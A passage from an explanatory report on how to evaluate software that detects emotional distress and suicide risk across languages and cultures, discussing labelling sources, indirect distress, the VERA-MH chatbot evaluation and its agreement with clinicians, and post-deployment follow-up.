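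No clinicians or native speakers checked the conversations, and Xu and Abdullah accept that they can't fully separate the effects of weak conversations from those of weak judges. They recommend treating each localised patient as new and validating it separately. Until that happens, a high score shows that software can recognise an American description of depression written in Bengali, which may not be how depressed Bengali speakers describe themselves.

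### Who supplied the label

A test set should record who labelled each message, where they come from, and whether they judged what the writer felt, what the writer expressed or how ill the writer was. In CEDAR, native speakers of each language chose the correct answers. This is better than translating English speakers' labels, but a native reader can still misread the writer.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested whether readers identify a writer's emotions better when they are demographically similar to the writer. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to label the emotions expressed in 729 of their own posts. Three readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race labelled each post, as did three who differed in at least two of these. Average F1 against the writers' own labels was 0.32 for similar readers and 0.28 for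 the others. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the disagreement between readers and writers. Even similar readers found only 29 per cent of the emotions that writers had reported.

Five language models did better than either group, with an F1 of 0.40, although similar readers matched or beat them on sadness and grief. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their answers only slightly. Everyone in the study lived in the same country, so the gap between readers from different countries could well be larger.

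The best test sets would have several kinds of label for the same message:

| Source of the label | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Readers from the writer's population | How the message comes across locally | They may all misread it in the same way |
| The writer | What the writer felt or meant to express | Writers may hide distress or not recognise it |
| A clinician | Whether the writer needs treatment | The clinician may apply standards from elsewhere |

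Cases where local readers' labels disagree with writers' own reports are often the most informative. If readers find a message calm but its writer reports feeling hopeless, software trained on readers' labels will probably miss people like this writer, and adding more readers won't help.

### Quiet and indirect distress

Explicit statements of distress are easier to detect, so a high overall score can hide failures on indirect ones. If 80 per cent of test messages mention suicide openly and the software detects 90 per cent of those, it can miss 60 per cent of the indirect messages and still have an overall recall of 80 per cent. Developers should report separate results for agitated and flat messages, and for direct and indirect ones. They should also include flat messages from people who are well, because software could otherwise pass by treating everyone who writes flatly as depressed.

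*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), one of the more thorough public tests, is an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal, and it tries to cover indirect distress. An AI model plays 100 imaginary users, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. The users also differ in how openly they talk about suicide. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Another model then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, to judge whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. Testing one company's chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026.

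In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version against six clinicians, using 90 conversations with 10 imaginary users. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the main AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Agreement was good overall, but the four AI judges they tried recognised only 77 to 85 per cent of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, which is what a safety test most needs to catch. Agreement also seemed lower when users disclosed less.

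The indirect users may not have been very indirect, either. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user talked about suicide matched the instructions only 36.5 per cent of the time, and random ratings across the three levels of openness would have matched about a third of the time. A chatbot's score on the "low disclosure" users in that version is therefore weak evidence of how it handles people who only hint. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

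The chatbots' main failure was not asking about suicidal thoughts or safety, which a test of detection alone would have missed. Clinicians judged that the chatbot had failed to ask in 53 per cent of their ratings, but that it had overlooked a risk in only 1.5 per cent.

VERA-MH exists only in English, and Belli and colleagues say its users mainly reflect the population and values of the United States. They left race out of the user descriptions to avoid stereotypes. They warn against translating the test automatically, partly because indirect references to suicide vary. A good result is therefore not evidence that a chatbot is safe in Hindi or Swahili. The six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed and paid for the test, so outside clinicians might agree with them less.

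### Following people after deployment

No test set can fully predict what happens once real people use the software. A company can follow up on alarms to see how many were justified, but that won't reveal the people the software missed. The company also has to interpret outcomes carefully, because if an alarm leads to help and the person recovers, the alarm may look false in the records. Some groups may also have less access to hospitals, which would make their crises less likely to appear in the data.

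To find missed cases, the company could offer a clinical assessment to some people who did not set off the alarm. Finding cases this way would be slow if those people were chosen at random. If group B has 100,000 users, 1 per cent of them are at risk and the alarm misses 500 of those at risk, a random sample of 1,000 people without an alarm would include only about five missed cases.

It would be more efficient to assess people who scored just below the threshold, between 5 and 6. In group B, about one in seven of them would be at risk, compared with one in 100 in group A. The company would quickly see that the same score meant something different in the two groups. This method would still miss the 16 per cent of at-risk people in group B who score below 5, so the company should also keep a smaller random sample. Some people will decline the assessment, and they may be the ones hiding the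 most distress.

### When no label is plainly right

When careful people from two populations disagree about a message and no further evidence settles it, a majority vote would favour the group with more raters. Even within one population, a vote can hide a lot of disagreement. Spring Health's clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of their paired judgements, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The scoring rules explain some of this, since a different answer to one question could move a chatbot from the best rating to the worst.

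Evaluators can start by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Whether someone is likely to attempt suicide is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it yet. But whether a chatbot should challenge a man who believes he has failed his family is partly a question of value, and two populations may reasonably want different replies. A test that accepted only one of those replies as correct would penalise a chatbot for following the other population's values.

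Evaluators should then keep each group's labels and check whether the disagreement changes the decision. Suppose clinicians from one country estimate a 40 per cent chance that a writer is in danger, and clinicians from another estimate 10 per cent. Under the thresholds in the earlier example, a platform should offer help above 2 per cent and remove the post above 30 per cent. Both estimates support offering help, so the platform can do that without deciding which group is right, but only the 40 per cent estimate supports removing the post.

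Removing a mismatch requires choosing whose judgement counts. The judgement of the writer's own population should usually take priority, because its members are more likely to understand the message and will live with the consequences. But if a community treats despair as a normal part of life, its members may label a dangerous message as ordinary, and software that copied their labels would leave the writer without help.
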